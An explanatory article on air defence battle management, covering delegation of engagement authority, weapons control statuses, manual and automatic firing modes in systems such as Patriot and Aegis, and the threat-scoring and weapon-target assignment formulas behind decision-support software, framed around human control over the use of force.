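# Battle management, weapons control and human control over the use of force

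## What is battle management, and why does it include control of weapons?

Battle management is the military term for directing forces during a fight. It involves deciding which aircraft, ship or missile battery will deal with which threat, and then telling the crews. The practice comes from air defence, where an attack can be over in minutes and no single pilot or gun crew sees the whole sky. Battle managers work at screens in bunkers, warships and aircraft, and their orders determine much of what other people fire at, though most of them never fire a weapon themselves.

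The United States and NATO fly the E-3 AWACS, a converted Boeing 707 with a rotating radar on its back and no weapons. An officer aboard, called an air battle manager, might see a track on the screen, a symbol for an object that the radar has picked up some 200 nautical miles away. The object is moving towards defended airspace and does not answer the coded radio query to which friendly aircraft reply automatically. The air battle manager picks two fighters already in the air, gives the pilots a heading and an altitude, and keeps reading out the track's position as they close on it. Someone on the crew may then declare the track hostile, and one of the pilots may fire.

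Rhone, then a US Air Force major, pointed out in *Battle Management as a Basic Air Force Doctrine Operational Function* (2008) that a captain or a first lieutenant may have to make that declaration, and that a wrong call could lead to the destruction of a non-military aircraft. NATO crews practise the routine in peacetime. On one eight-hour flight, described in *Inside NATO's 'eyes in the sky'* (Kravchenko, 2026), a multinational crew watched the Black Sea region and coordinated fighters from four allied countries in an air defence exercise.

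Battle management began as a way to direct weapons. Georgulis (2025), in *Reclaiming Air Superiority*, traces it to the Battle of Britain in 1940, when the Royal Air Force fed reports from radar stations and human observers into operations rooms. Plotters there updated aircraft positions on a large map, and a blackboard showed which squadrons were airborne, fighting or returning. The purpose was to send a small number of Spitfires and Hurricanes to the right place.

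*Eyes Above the Battlespace* (Renwick, 2026) describes radar aircraft as an airborne extension of ground and ship radar that only gradually took on battle management. Georgulis reports that in the 1991 Gulf War, American and Saudi E-3s controlled 85 percent of all sorties and had a part in 38 of the coalition's 41 air-to-air kills. Rhone counts 39. Neither count measures how much the crews contributed to each kill, which could be anything from a warning to step-by-step directions. The training of these officers shows the purpose of the job more clearly. Tyndall Air Force Base, which ran the American course, once gave its graduates a "weapons controller" badge, and a squadron commander there said the goal was to "kill the enemy as quickly and efficiently as possible without fratricide".

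### Command, control and two definitions of battle management

Coleman, a US Air Force colonel who led the wing that prepares forces for command and control (C2), wrote in *Command and Control Terms of Reference* (2022) that command is the authority to tell someone what to do, and control is the act of telling them. Together, they mean a commander's exercise of authority and direction over assigned forces to carry out a mission. C2 happens at every level. A president orders a campaign, an air commander issues the air tasking order that schedules a theatre's missions, and a battle manager chooses where to send the next fighters to take off.

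Two American doctrinal publications define battle management differently, and the more recent one explicitly includes directing weapons. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017) defines it as "the management of activities within the operational environment" under the direction of the proper authority, which involves "visualizing where, when, and with which forces" to act against a given threat. (The Joint Chiefs issued a new edition in April 2023, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations*.) The U.S. Air Force's *Command and Control* (2025) keeps the phrase about managing activities but adds four stages: planning, preparing, executing and assessing. Battle management is command and control (C2) in the executing stage, and it includes "directing weapons, sensors, and support" within the level of risk that the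 commander accepts.

"Visualizing" understates what the officer in the E-3 does. Coleman's paraphrase of the joint passage uses "determining", which is more accurate, and the Joint Chiefs also list directing and controlling the correct action among the things a battle manager must do well. The joint and Air Force texts therefore differ mostly in emphasis, though the Air Force wording has the advantage of naming weapons explicitly.

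Weapons are only part of battle management. The US Air Force's own example of it comes from April 2010, when an Icelandic volcano closed much of Europe's airspace and an American operations centre rerouted hundreds of airlift, tanker and medical flights. The term covers directing whatever a force is using at the time, which in an air defence fight means fighters and missiles.

The boundary between battle management and C2 is less settled, even among sources describing the same crews in the same service. Coleman treats battle management as a subset of C2, and the Air Force treats it as C2 during execution. Georgulis calls it distinct from C2, which he says provides the structure of authority that battle managers work within.

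### Three meanings of "control"

Much of the confusion comes from the word "control", which soldiers and engineers use for at least three different things.

In US doctrine, "control" means the authority to employ certain forces, which a superior commander transfers to a subordinate commander. Only commanders can give or receive it. In everyday military speech, control means directing, as when an officer gives a pilot a heading over the radio. In weapons control, it means the rules, orders and signals that determine whether, when and at what a crew or machine fires, including the guidance that steers a missile in flight. Standing orders such as "weapons tight", which lets air defence units fire only at targets identified as hostile, are control in this last sense.

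Space War's *With 'God's eyeview' on Libya, NATO strikes* (2011) describes two F-16s over Tripoli during the Libyan war whose pilots found a missile launch site near a building and asked to drop a pair of 500-pound bombs. An AWACS radar aircraft off the coast passed the request to a NATO operations centre in Italy, where analysts and legal advisers weighed the risk to civilians. The operations centre was responsible for authorising the strike, the radar aircraft for directing it, and the pilots for releasing the bombs.

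Information can also flow the other way. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Command From the Air* recounts a strike during the Iraq war in which an E-3 received the "go" signal and sent the target's coordinates to a B-1B bomber, whose crew typed them in. Twelve minutes later, the target was in ruins. The bomber crew released the weapons, but the target had already been chosen when the battle managers passed it to them.

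In its 2025 doctrine, the Air Force notes that people say "control" when an AWACS directs aircraft. It considers this incorrect, because control relates to authority and the AWACS crew is conducting battle management. This distinction is fairly new. For over 45 years, the service's leading principle was "centralized control, decentralized execution". *Distributed Control* (Coleman, 2023) describes how this became "centralized command, distributed control, and decentralized execution" in 2021, a change meant to separate the authority of command from the work of control. Coleman still defined control as an act, whereas the 2025 doctrine treats it as an authority.

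The crew of a radar aircraft can have the power to order an attack even though, under the Air Force's correction, the aircraft does not exercise control in the doctrinal sense. The same publication lists authorities that the air commander may delegate to an AWACS crew or a ground radar centre, including the authority to identify a track, to commit forces against it and to engage it. Engagement authority is the power to order an attack on a particular target, so a crew that holds it can decide that an aircraft will be shot down. An outsider could easily misread the correction to mean that nobody aboard has this power.

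### The argument over "BMC2"

Manufacturers, programme offices and many officers avoid these distinctions by using the compound term "battle management, command and control", or BMC2. Coleman argues that the term should be dropped because it does not appear in US doctrine and, if battle management is already part of C2, is redundant. He compares it to combining "air superiority" with "defensive counter air", one of its branches, into a single unnecessary acronym.

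Coleman's more practical complaint is that the term "BMC2" leaves requirements unclear. A system that pairs airborne fighters with threats has to do quite different things from one that prepares an air tasking order for a whole theatre, and an engineer can't tell from the term which of the two the buyer wants. He thinks such muddled language leads the services to pay for redundant research and testing.

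Usage over the years supports his point. *BMC2* (Gourley, 2003) uses the abbreviation for a component of the E-10A, a planned American surveillance aircraft. *Order In Chaos* (Nicholson and Rouleau, 2017) uses it for the large operations centres that run an air campaign from the ground. *Aerospace Advantage*, the Mitchell Institute's podcast on air power, has brought another term into use, "C2ABM", short for command-and-control air battle management.

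Conine (2014) was in charge of requirements for NATO's AWACS fleet and had more than 2,400 hours in the aircraft. In *Future Considerations of BMC2*, he describes BMC2 as turning a commander's guidance into action at the point of contact. He says crews must be able to carry out surveillance, identify what they detect, pass information up and down the command structure, and make timely decisions in the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. NATO delegates authority to these crews so that they can act on their own if they must. On this account, the combined name fits because the same people do all these tasks at the same consoles, and may do several within a minute.

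A story Rhone retells from a 1999 article shows the same difficulty in dividing the job into parts. When a classmate asked an officer named Liepmann what he did for a living, Liepmann gave a long answer that covered weapons control, surveillance, identification, weapons assignment and battle direction. The classmate replied, "Sounds like you're in C2."

Conine is convincing about crews, because a battle manager who could see tracks but not assign fighters to them would be of little use. He is less convincing about software products, which need not do everything their users do. A buyer or an investigator has to know which parts of the job the software does. Coleman is more convincing on this point, but his remedy would not give them enough information. He would have people say "battle management" when they mean the tactical job, but that term covers rerouting cargo flights around volcanic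 ash as well as assigning a fighter to a hostile track. A programme can therefore have the correct doctrinal name without its connection to weapons being clear.

### Information display or part of a weapon

The term "battle management" can leave readers guessing what it covers, even within one document. The Advanced Battle Management System is a US Air Force programme to link sensors, commanders and weapons through shared networks. The Air Force's 2025 doctrine first describes it as a way to "share data across multiple weapons systems", then, in the next paragraph, as an AI-powered C2 system that enables "rapid detection, identification, and engagement of targets across all domains". The American missile defence network has an equally broad name, Command and Control, Battle Management, and Communications.

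Both descriptions of the Air Force programme can be true, and a vendor or a ministry can choose whichever suits the audience. The choice affects which questions people ask about errors. If the product is described as a display, a wrong symbol on the screen looks like a data-quality fault, but if it is described as part of a weapon, the same symbol is a possible cause of death, and testers and lawyers have a reason to examine the code that drew it.

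Software is better classified by what it does with a single track than by its name. It may only turn radar returns into a symbol with a position and a speed. It may also attach an identity, such as friendly or hostile, then propose a weapon for that target (known as weapon-target assignment), and finally send the order to a launcher. A product that stops at the symbol is a display, and one that sends firing orders is clearly part of a weapon. Products that stop at identifying targets or proposing weapons are harder to classify, because a person still acts after the software has finished but relies on its conclusions, and in a fast engagement may have no independent way to check them.

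### In the loop, on the loop

In debates about such systems, people usually classify them by what the operator has to do. A human is "in the loop" when a person must approve each attack, and "on the loop" when the system attacks unless a supervising person stops it. If the operator hesitates, looks away or loses the data link, the attack goes ahead with a human on the loop but not with a human in the loop.

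Military texts do not always make clear whether they are describing an in-the-loop or an on-the-loop arrangement. The Joint Chiefs wrote in 2017 that automated aids for managing sensors and pairing weapons let operators "manage by exception", meaning that people handle the unusual cases and leave the rest to the machine. If someone must still order each shot, the arrangement is in-the-loop, though operators have delegated much of the thinking. If the system proceeds from pairing to launch without such an order, it is on-the-loop. The Joint Chiefs warned in the same paragraph that automated systems "are not infallible" and that operators must use sound judgment, but this is good advice for both arrangements and does not show which one they meant.

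An autonomous weapon system is a weapon system that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by a person. An on-the-loop weapon therefore counts as autonomous, because its supervisor can intervene but does not have to approve each attack. The definition does not require artificial intelligence, so it includes a ship's gun with decades-old electronics that fires by itself at incoming missiles.

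A decision support system is software that gathers information, ranks options or proposes targets, and leaves the formal decision to a person. It can use the most advanced AI available without being an autonomous weapon, as long as an officer approves each strike. An officer who accepts every proposal within seconds, with no means of checking any of them, still formally makes the decision. Cases like this are largely why campaigners and governments have proposed "meaningful human control", the standard that people must have enough understanding, time and power over an attack to actually make the decision themselves.

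A product can also move from one category to the other even if its main calculation stays the same. Software that recommends two fighters to the officer in the E-3 is a decision support system. If an engineer connects the same kind of recommendation to a missile battery that launches unless somebody presses a key to stop it, the software becomes part of an autonomous weapon system.

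## Who gives the order to fire in an air defence battle?

Who gives the order to fire depends mostly on the type of threat. In American practice, a sector commander or someone more senior normally decides whether to shoot at an aircraft. A missile battery decides for itself whether to shoot at a ballistic missile, and a small unit with short-range weapons decides whether to shoot at a cruise missile or a drone. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give this division as an example in their 2017 doctrine, and commanders can change it during a campaign. Some weapons also have an automatic mode, in which they fire under settings that people chose earlier, without anyone ordering the individual shot.

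### One engagement, step by step

*U.S. Army Air and Missile Defense Operations* (U.S. Army, 2020) divides an engagement into surveillance, detection, tracking and identification, threat evaluation and weapon assignment, the attack, and assessment. The other services use different words for similar actions.

Patriot, an American surface-to-air missile system that can shoot at aircraft, cruise missiles and shorter-range ballistic missiles, is a convenient example. Hawley (2017) describes how it works in *Patriot Wars*, drawing on more than 35 years' experience of army air defence, much of it as an engineering psychologist. Each battery has a radar, launchers and a control station for the crew. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries, and an air force command post above it holds the authority to engage. Suppose one of these batteries is guarding an airfield when an object enters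 its radar coverage.

The radar detects the object without any help from the crew, but planners have already influenced what it can detect by deciding where to put it, when to switch it on and which way to point it (Patriot's radar covers a sector, not the full circle). The Joint Chiefs explain that a computer process or a human operator must evaluate the radar returns and turn them into a track before the crew can act on them. The crew can doubt the symbol on the screen, but they usually cannot see the object, and occasionally there is no object. Hawley mentions a ballistic missile track in 2003 that turned out to be electromagnetic interference.

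Next, someone or something has to work out whether the track is friendly or hostile. Positive identification uses evidence about the object itself, such as its reply to a coded radio query, its point of origin, or a report from a pilot sent to look at it. Procedural identification uses its behaviour. Planners publish routes, altitudes and times for friendly aircraft, and crews assume that any aircraft that keeps to them is friendly. If an aircraft breaks these rules and nobody has positively identified it, crews may assume that it is hostile. A friendly aircraft with a broken radio and a wrong heading can therefore look much like an attacker.

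The Army also gives its crews hostile criteria, which are conditions for treating an object as an enemy. An aircraft may meet them by attacking, appearing to be in an attack posture or failing to give a friendly code, and a drone may meet them just by watching friendly troops. Ballistic missiles generally count as hostile because their flight path is distinctive. Identifying an object as a ballistic missile therefore practically settles whose it is, and software usually makes that identification.

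Software can assign the friendly or hostile label too. Patriot has this function, as do aircraft carriers and ships with Aegis, the combat system of the US Navy's cruisers and destroyers. The Joint Chiefs note that automatic identification reduces the workload ("no man in the loop") but can also lead to attacks on friendly forces or civilians, or protect an enemy by mistake. A related shortcut, which the Joint Chiefs compare to "guilt by association", copies one aircraft's identity to others flying with it. They add that people in different units may not see the same identity information because data links and displays vary, so they suggest that planners consider limiting the number of identity symbols.

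Software then estimates what the object is heading for, and where and when it will hit. It can then rank the threats and propose a launcher and a missile for each. The crew can refuse the proposal, and unless the system is in automatic mode, nothing launches until a person agrees.

To fire at an aircraft, a Patriot crew normally needs an order from higher command, which arrives by voice or data link. The operator can still abort the missile in flight, but a soldier cannot abort a Stinger, a small missile that homes in on its target unaided.

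Finally, the crew or the system judges whether the target is destroyed and whether to fire again. The Army calls this sequence shoot-look-shoot. When there is no time to look, a unit may fire a salvo of two missiles almost at once, or a ripple of missiles at set intervals. Both improve the odds of a hit but remove a pause in which someone might notice a mistake.

### How authority travels

The authority to order an attack starts with the joint force commander, who runs the whole campaign. This commander normally delegates it to an area air defence commander, who usually also commands the campaign's air forces. In a large theatre, the area commander may delegate it to commanders of regions and sectors, who may be able to pass it on to a battalion or a single battery.

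Two other authorities come before engagement authority. Identification authority is the power to label a track, and commit authority is the power to get forces ready to attack it, for example by sending a fighter to intercept it or telling a battery to track it. The Joint Chiefs stress that permission to commit does not imply permission to engage, and that the decision to engage remains separate even when the same unit holds both authorities.

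In a crisis, this separation lets an area commander allow sector commanders to send up fighters at once while keeping the decision to shoot, so that a subordinate does not escalate the conflict by accident. The area commander may be the only person with engagement authority when there is no active conflict, but regional and sector commanders may receive it too once fighting is imminent.

Authority can also pass from one controlling unit to another during a battle. When an AWACS radar aircraft takes over a sector from a radar centre on the ground, the aircraft's crew and the units below it must all acknowledge the change, and again when the ground centre takes the sector back. The U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025) also allows for authority to be delegated to a base commander, who defends an airfield with the base's own weapons. By contrast, the interceptors that protect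 the United States itself from long-range missiles need a release authority that originates with the President.

American publications do not quite agree on how far down engagement authority should go. The Joint Chiefs advise a headquarters to keep it if the level of threat and the complexity of the fighting still allow that headquarters to manage the battle adequately. The Army wants its commanders to delegate it "to the lowest level possible", because networks of sensors and launchers will offer many more ways to attack a target. The U.S. Air Force's *Counterair Operations* (2019) says that modern communications let senior commanders direct individual missions from far away, and that some have come close to doing so, but it warns that this would probably not work in a fully stressed battle.

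The difference is smaller than it looks if the level of authority depends on the target. An aircraft may be friendly or civilian, and there is often some time to check, so there is a good case for keeping the decision to fire at a high level of command. With a ballistic missile, there is rarely such doubt and very little time. The Joint Chiefs themselves want authority over ballistic missile defence at the lowest practical level.

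Army officers command the soldiers in an air defence battery, but the area air defence commander, usually from another service, often decides what the battery shoots at. To connect the two, the Army places a fire control officer beside whoever holds engagement authority, who may be aboard a radar aircraft or an Aegis ship. The Army uses "kill chain" in an unusual sense, to mean the line of commanders who can authorise an attack.

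A battery's mode of control determines how often it must ask permission to fire. Under centralised control, which is normal for attacks on aircraft, it must ask for each track. Under decentralised control, it attacks under the existing rules while a higher headquarters watches and steps in only when necessary, for instance to protect a friendly aircraft or to stop two units from firing at the same target. The Joint Chiefs call this "management by exception". It resembles having a human on the loop, except that headquarters supervises a crew rather than a machine.

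In the third mode, "autonomous operations", a unit has lost all contact with headquarters. Its commander takes full responsibility for what the unit fires at, or fails to fire at, under the last rules and orders received. The name is misleading for anyone who knows the term from the debate about autonomous weapons.

### Standing rules and orders for one target

US doctrine names three tools that air defence commanders use to manage a battle: warning conditions, weapons control status and fire control orders.

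A warning condition describes how likely an attack is. White means an attack is improbable, yellow that it is probable, and red that it is imminent or under way. Regional and sector commanders may issue a higher warning than the area commander has set, but not a lower one. No colour gives permission to fire. The Joint Chiefs say a change of colour should not automatically trigger a specific action, though it is a reason to reconsider how ready the weapons are and what their crews may shoot at.

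Weapons control status is the standing rule on what crews may shoot at:

- **Weapons free:** crews may fire at anything that nobody has positively identified as friendly.
- **Weapons tight:** crews may fire only at targets identified as hostile. This is the normal status.
- **Weapons hold:** crews may fire only in self-defence or when a proper higher authority orders it.

Weapons free differs from weapons tight in allowing a crew to shoot at an object it cannot identify. Commanders can set one status for aircraft and another for ballistic missiles, or declare a weapons free zone around important government sites while the surrounding area stays at tight. US forces generally announce the status by voice or text chat, not over the data links that carry the tracks, so a crew that misses the message could be following an outdated status even though its tracks are current. No status removes the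 right of self-defence, and under weapons free or tight a unit directly threatened by a missile may normally shoot it down, "friend or foe".

Fire control orders deal with a single target or an emergency. The Joint Chiefs list three primary orders, and the Army adds "cover" and "engage hold".

| Order | What the unit does | Missiles already in flight |
|---|---|---|
| Engage | Attacks the target | Continue |
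| Cover | Tracks the target and reports when ready to fire | Not applicable |
| Cease engagement or cease fire | Stops firing at the target but may keep tracking it | Continue |
| Engage hold | Prevents an automatic attack on one target | Continue |
| Hold fire | Stops firing at once | The unit must stop them from hitting, if technically possible |

The terms are easy to confuse. "Weapons hold" is a standing rule, "hold fire" is an emergency order, and "engage hold" exempts one track from an automatic system. An officer who wants to save a friendly aircraft from a missile already in flight has to order "hold fire", because "cease fire" would let the missile continue.

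Commanders control fire in two ways. Under positive control, someone with authority looks at a live track and sends an order about it. Under procedural control, the crew applies rules that others set beforehand, including the weapons control status and the criteria for declaring a target hostile. The Army typically uses positive control when Patriot engages aircraft. It more often uses procedural control for Avenger, a vehicle that carries Stinger missiles, whose crew identifies the target by eye and checks it against the rules. Avenger crews and units that shoot down rockets and mortar shells often cannot wait for a request to go up the chain of command and an answer to come back.

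Positive control is better when headquarters knows more than the crew, perhaps because it has just heard from a missing pilot. It requires a working link and enough time to use it. Procedural control works without either, but it cannot account for circumstances that nobody foresaw when writing the rules.

### A time budget

A simple calculation shows how little time there can be. The figures are illustrative and do not describe a particular weapon.

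A radar detects a cruise missile 25 kilometres away, flying at 250 metres per second, so it will arrive in 100 seconds. The defenders want to hit it at least 5 kilometres out, which means within 80 seconds. An interceptor averaging 750 metres per second takes nearly 7 seconds to fly 5 kilometres, so the crew must fire within about 73 seconds of detection. If tracking and identification take 30 seconds, 43 seconds remain for the decision. If eight missiles arrive together, one person deciding on them in turn has about 5 seconds for each.

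The time left for the decision is

*T* = (*D* − *K*)/*v* − *K*/*u* − *s*

where *D* is the distance at detection, *K* is the closest acceptable distance for the hit, *v* is the missile's speed, *u* is the interceptor's average speed and *s* is the time needed for tracking and identification. The result changes a great deal with the assumptions.

| Illustrative case | Time left to decide | Time for each of eight missiles |
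|---|---|---|
| As above | 43 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Detection at 50 km | 143 seconds | 18 seconds |
| Time kept for a second shot | 28 seconds | 3.5 seconds |
| Missile at 500 metres per second | 3 seconds | 0.4 seconds |

The third case allows for shoot-look-shoot. If the crew needs 5 seconds to see whether the first interceptor has worked, that interceptor must reach the target about 8 kilometres out, and the crew must fire it by second 58. Allowing for a second shot therefore leaves the crew about 15 seconds less to decide. Asking a higher headquarters for permission could easily take as long.

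Real crews can ease the pressure by dividing the targets among several operators or by having a commander approve an attack on a whole group with one order. Earlier warning helps most, because in the original case each extra kilometre of detection range adds 4 seconds. None of this helps much against the faster missile. With 3 seconds left for eight targets, a person could at best approve the whole list without reading it. The realistic alternatives are to let the machine fire or to accept that some missiles will get through.

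### Manual, semi-automatic and automatic modes

The crews of many air defence systems can choose how much the machine does. In manual mode, people carry out most of the steps. In semi-automatic mode, the machine prepares the attack and a person authorises it. In automatic mode, the machine attacks unless a person stops it.

Patriot can operate with a human in the loop or on the loop, using the same radar, missiles and crew. In semi-automatic mode, a human is in the loop because the system will not fire unless an operator authorises the attack. In automatic mode, a human is on the loop because the system will fire unless an operator halts the attack.

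A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic for Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system briefly deployed in the 1970s to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard's computer ran most of the battle once it had permission to start. Hawley considers this reasonable for a nuclear war, but not for the lower and more crowded airspace that Patriot defends, where misidentification is much more likely. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles left too little time for a person to take part directly in each attack.

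Hawley's main complaint is that the automatic mode is "mostly an all-or-none" choice, which gives operators few chances to influence the machine's decisions. The "engage hold" order gives them one by letting a crew exempt a single track while the rest of the system stays automatic. But it is a narrow remedy, because the Army uses it mainly to avoid firing twice at the same target, and an operator has to suspect a particular track before exempting it.

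The U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) describes Aegis as an automated system for command and weapons control "from detection to kill". Its radar can search, track more than 100 targets and guide missiles at the same time. A Navy specification, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, requires manuals for ships' combat systems in general to explain what each system can do in manual, semi-automatic and automatic operation.

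The same specification shows that when a ship's system reacts automatically, people have decided in advance how it should react. The manuals must cover entering "doctrine" into the combat system by hand. Doctrine here means instructions to the computer that "adjust and select automated system reactions" to threats. An officer might, for example, set the system to respond automatically to fast, low objects approaching from a certain direction. If a missile fitting that description appears hours later, the system acts on the officer's earlier decision without a further order.

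Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that protects ships at close range, is more automated. According to the US Navy's fact file, it can search, detect, evaluate, track, attack and assess the result by itself. It is meant for missiles that have passed a ship's other defences, when hardly any time is left. *Close-In Weapons Subsystem*, a training text for the sailors who maintain naval weapons, lists an automatic and a manual mode for use against air targets. *Last line of defense*, by the manufacturer RTX, adds that the newer Block 1B version has control stations where operators can visually track and identify targets before an attack. People can therefore take part when the target is slow enough, such as a helicopter or a small boat.

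The US Army's Integrated Air and Missile Defense Battle Command System, or IBCS, changes who can give the order to fire. Older army systems tied each set of launchers closely to its own radar and control station. In 2020 the Army was developing IBCS to connect all its air defence sensors, launchers and command posts in a single network. The Army expected battalions and smaller units to keep directing most engagements, but brigade and theatre headquarters would have better tools to direct them and could receive engagement authority when the situation called for it. With such a network, the technical connection to a launcher no longer determines who can order it to fire, so the written delegation of authority matters more.

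In all these systems, switching to automatic mode moves the human decision earlier. Someone still has to turn the weapon on, choose the mode, define which objects count as threats and decide how long the settings stay in force. The people who make these decisions can be held responsible for them, but they are deciding about a category of object under expected conditions. An officer who authorises a single attack can take into account that an airliner is late or that a friendly pilot has reported a fault. If the officer instead switched on automatic mode an hour earlier, they could not have known either fact and have to rely on someone noticing it in time to intervene.

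Commanders sometimes try to get the later decision back. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, after Patriot had shot down a British aircraft, batteries stayed in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. Hawley thinks commanders wanted a "second look" before each attack. This restored a human decision, but an order to ready the launchers could now have the same effect as an order to fire. When a false ballistic missile track appeared, the tactical director at battalion headquarters said "bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. Because they were in automatic mode, Patriot fired and destroyed a US Navy F-18.

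## What does the software decide when it matches weapons to targets?

Software that recommends weapons to an air defence crew usually makes two calculations. Threat evaluation scores how dangerous each track is, and weapon-target assignment then pairs weapons with tracks. A crew with five seconds for each missile is unlikely to work out a plan of its own, so it may consider only the plan on the screen.

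### Scoring the threats

A threat score combines capability and intent. *Threat evaluation and weapon assignment decision support* (Roux and van Vuuren, 2007) describes capability as the harm an aircraft or missile could do, judged from its weapons, the size of its formation and its distance from the site it might attack. Intent is the will to do that harm, which software has to infer from speed, heading, altitude, radar emissions and patterns of movement. Roux and van Vuuren consider capability fairly straightforward to assess, but intent often very subjective.

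Naval officers do something similar. According to *Three Simulation Models of Naval Air Defense*, Liebhaber and Smith found in 2000 that officers compared each contact with mental templates built from 22 factors. The most important factors included signal emissions, course, speed, altitude, point of origin and distance. For each factor, officers associated a range of values with friendly, neutral or hostile aircraft. In *Air Threat Assessment*, Liebhaber and Feher used a series of such studies to develop a model of threat assessment and guidelines for displaying it.

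The choice of factors can change the ranking. A missile 20 kilometres away and flying at 250 metres per second will arrive in 80 seconds, while one 30 kilometres away at 500 metres per second will arrive in 60. The first missile ranks higher if the score is based on distance, but the second ranks higher if it is based on time to impact. The order may change again if the score includes the value of what each missile threatens, for example if the first is heading for a fuel depot and the second for an empty field.

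Autenrieb and Ostermann (2025), in *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making*, describe a typical way of combining such factors. For each pairing of an interceptor and a target, the software takes the distance, the relative speed, the target's threat level and its relevance to the mission, multiplies each by its own weight, and adds the results. Somebody has to choose the weights, which Autenrieb and Ostermann call "brittle and scenario-dependent".

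The threat score does not establish whose aircraft it is, and Roux and van Vuuren recommend keeping identification separate from threat evaluation. Typically, only tracks labelled hostile or unknown go on to threat evaluation, depending on the rules the fire control officer has set. An unidentified airliner can therefore receive a threat score and a place in the queue.

### The assignment formula

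The standard problem is to choose the numbers *x*ᵢⱼ that minimise

Σⱼ *V*ⱼ Πᵢ (1 − *p*ᵢⱼ)^*x*ᵢⱼ

subject to Σⱼ *x*ᵢⱼ ≤ *w*ᵢ for every weapon type *i*. The symbols mean:

- *x*ᵢⱼ is the number of weapons of type *i* sent against threat *j*, which must be zero or a positive whole number.
- *V*ⱼ is the value of threat *j*, meaning how much damage the defenders expect if it gets through.
- *p*ᵢⱼ is the probability that one weapon of type *i* destroys threat *j*.
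- *w*ᵢ is the number of weapons of type *i* available.
- Σⱼ means adding up over all the threats, and Πᵢ means multiplying over all the weapon types.

If a shot has probability *p* of destroying a threat, the threat survives it with probability 1 − *p*. Multiplying these survival probabilities for every shot fired at the threat gives the probability that it survives them all, and multiplying the result by the threat's value gives the expected damage. The software looks for the plan with the smallest total expected damage across all threats.

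Suppose there are two threats, with values of 10 and 6, and two weapons of different types. Weapon A destroys threat 1 with probability 0.9 and threat 2 with probability 0.8. For weapon B, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.3. If both weapons are used, there are four possible plans.

| Plan | Expected damage if threat 2 has a value of 6 | Expected damage if threat 2 has a value of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A at threat 1, B at threat 2 | 5.2 | 1.7 |
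| B at threat 1, A at threat 2 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| Both at threat 1 | 6.2 | 1.2 |
| Both at threat 2 | 10.84 | 10.14 |

Assigning weapon A to threat 2 and weapon B to threat 1 leaves expected damage of 10 × 0.2 + 6 × 0.2 = 3.2. Sending the best weapon, A, at the most valuable threat, as many people would, leaves 10 × 0.1 + 6 × 0.7 = 5.2. The first plan is better because B is nearly as good as A against threat 1 but would probably fail against threat 2.

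If somebody lowers the value of threat 2 from 6 to 1, the best plan sends both weapons at threat 1 and leaves threat 2 unopposed. With *V* as the value of threat 2, the swapped plan leaves 2 + 0.2*V* and the plan that ignores threat 2 leaves 0.2 + *V*, so the best plan changes when *V* falls below 2.25. The radar picture is the same either way, so whether anyone tries to stop threat 2 depends on a judgement about what it might hit.

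The probabilities matter as much as the values. With the original values, the obvious plan is best if weapon B's true chance against threat 1 is below 0.6 rather than the assumed 0.8.

The formula also ignores the cost of each missile, so an extra shot always looks worthwhile if it has any chance of a hit. Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues (2026), in *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems*, point out that real defenders do not fire everything they have, and suggest adding the cost of each weapon to the calculation. In the example with threat 2 valued at 1, a cost above 0.8 would be enough to leave weapon B unfired.

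Multiplying the survival chances gives threat 1 only a 2 percent chance of surviving both weapons. This assumes that a miss by one weapon doesn't make the other more likely to miss. But if both rely on the same faulty track, both could easily miss.

Most importantly for human control, the formula has no term for shooting down the wrong aircraft. It counts every object as a threat, and destroying a threat always lowers the total. Any doubt about an aircraft's identity has to be handled either before the formula is applied, through the labels on the tracks, or afterward, by a person who refuses the plan.

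Another version of the problem attaches the value to the places under attack. Hosein and Athans call this the asset-based problem in *THE DYNAMIC WEAPON-TARGET ASSIGNMENT PROBLEM*. It can lead to very different assignments. If five missiles are heading for one airfield and any one of them would destroy it, stopping four saves nothing. A defence without enough interceptors for all five may do better to give up the airfield and protect something else.

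### Who chooses the numbers

People choose most of these numbers, or the methods that produce them, before the fight. *A Novel Two-Stage Dynamic Decision Support based Optimal Threat Evaluation* (2009) describes a system that uses libraries of threats and weapons to get its kill probabilities and an index of how lethal each pairing is. Engineers and intelligence analysts have to fill such libraries with test results and estimates, and an estimate for a new enemy missile may be little more than a guess. Commanders and their staffs set the priorities. The US Army's targeting manual, *FM 3-60 (FM 6-20-10)*, includes sample forms for this, including a list of the targets most worth attacking and a table of guidance on how to attack them.

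Programmers and officers also set thresholds, such as the score at which a track enters the list. The officer who approves the final plan may have had no part in these choices.

A good argument for setting values early is that a staff with a week to spare can debate whether a power station matters more than a runway, and can ask a lawyer or a local official, while a lieutenant in the middle of an attack can't. But values can go out of date. If families take shelter in a warehouse that the staff gave a low value, the software will keep using that value until somebody changes it.

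Roux and van Vuuren write that the fire control officer gets a prioritised list of threats, proposals for which weapon should engage which threat, and information such as the locations of the defended sites. They add that developers typically keep the inner workings of these systems secret, so outsiders can't be sure what a particular product displays. In the published design, the officer sees the results of the calculation but little of what went into it.

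In the worked example, the software would propose "A to threat 2, B to threat 1". The officer would see the same proposal whether threat 2 had a value of 6 or 2.3, although at 2.3 a tiny change would leave that threat unopposed. A list of pairings does not show the values, the kill probabilities, when anyone last checked them, or how close the second-best plan came.

A designer could add some of this, perhaps by showing the second-best option and the value at which the recommendation would change. But Roux and van Vuuren warn against overloading operators with information, and it takes experiments to find out how recommendations affect battle managers. The US Air Force has begun to run them. The South African doctrine that Roux and van Vuuren describe keeps a human in the loop, but the officer approves a recommendation without seeing most of what it is based on.

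### Why exact answers are hard

The number of possible plans grows very quickly with the number of weapons and threats. There are four possible plans for two weapons and two threats, 10 billion for ten of each, and about 100 trillion trillion for twenty of each.

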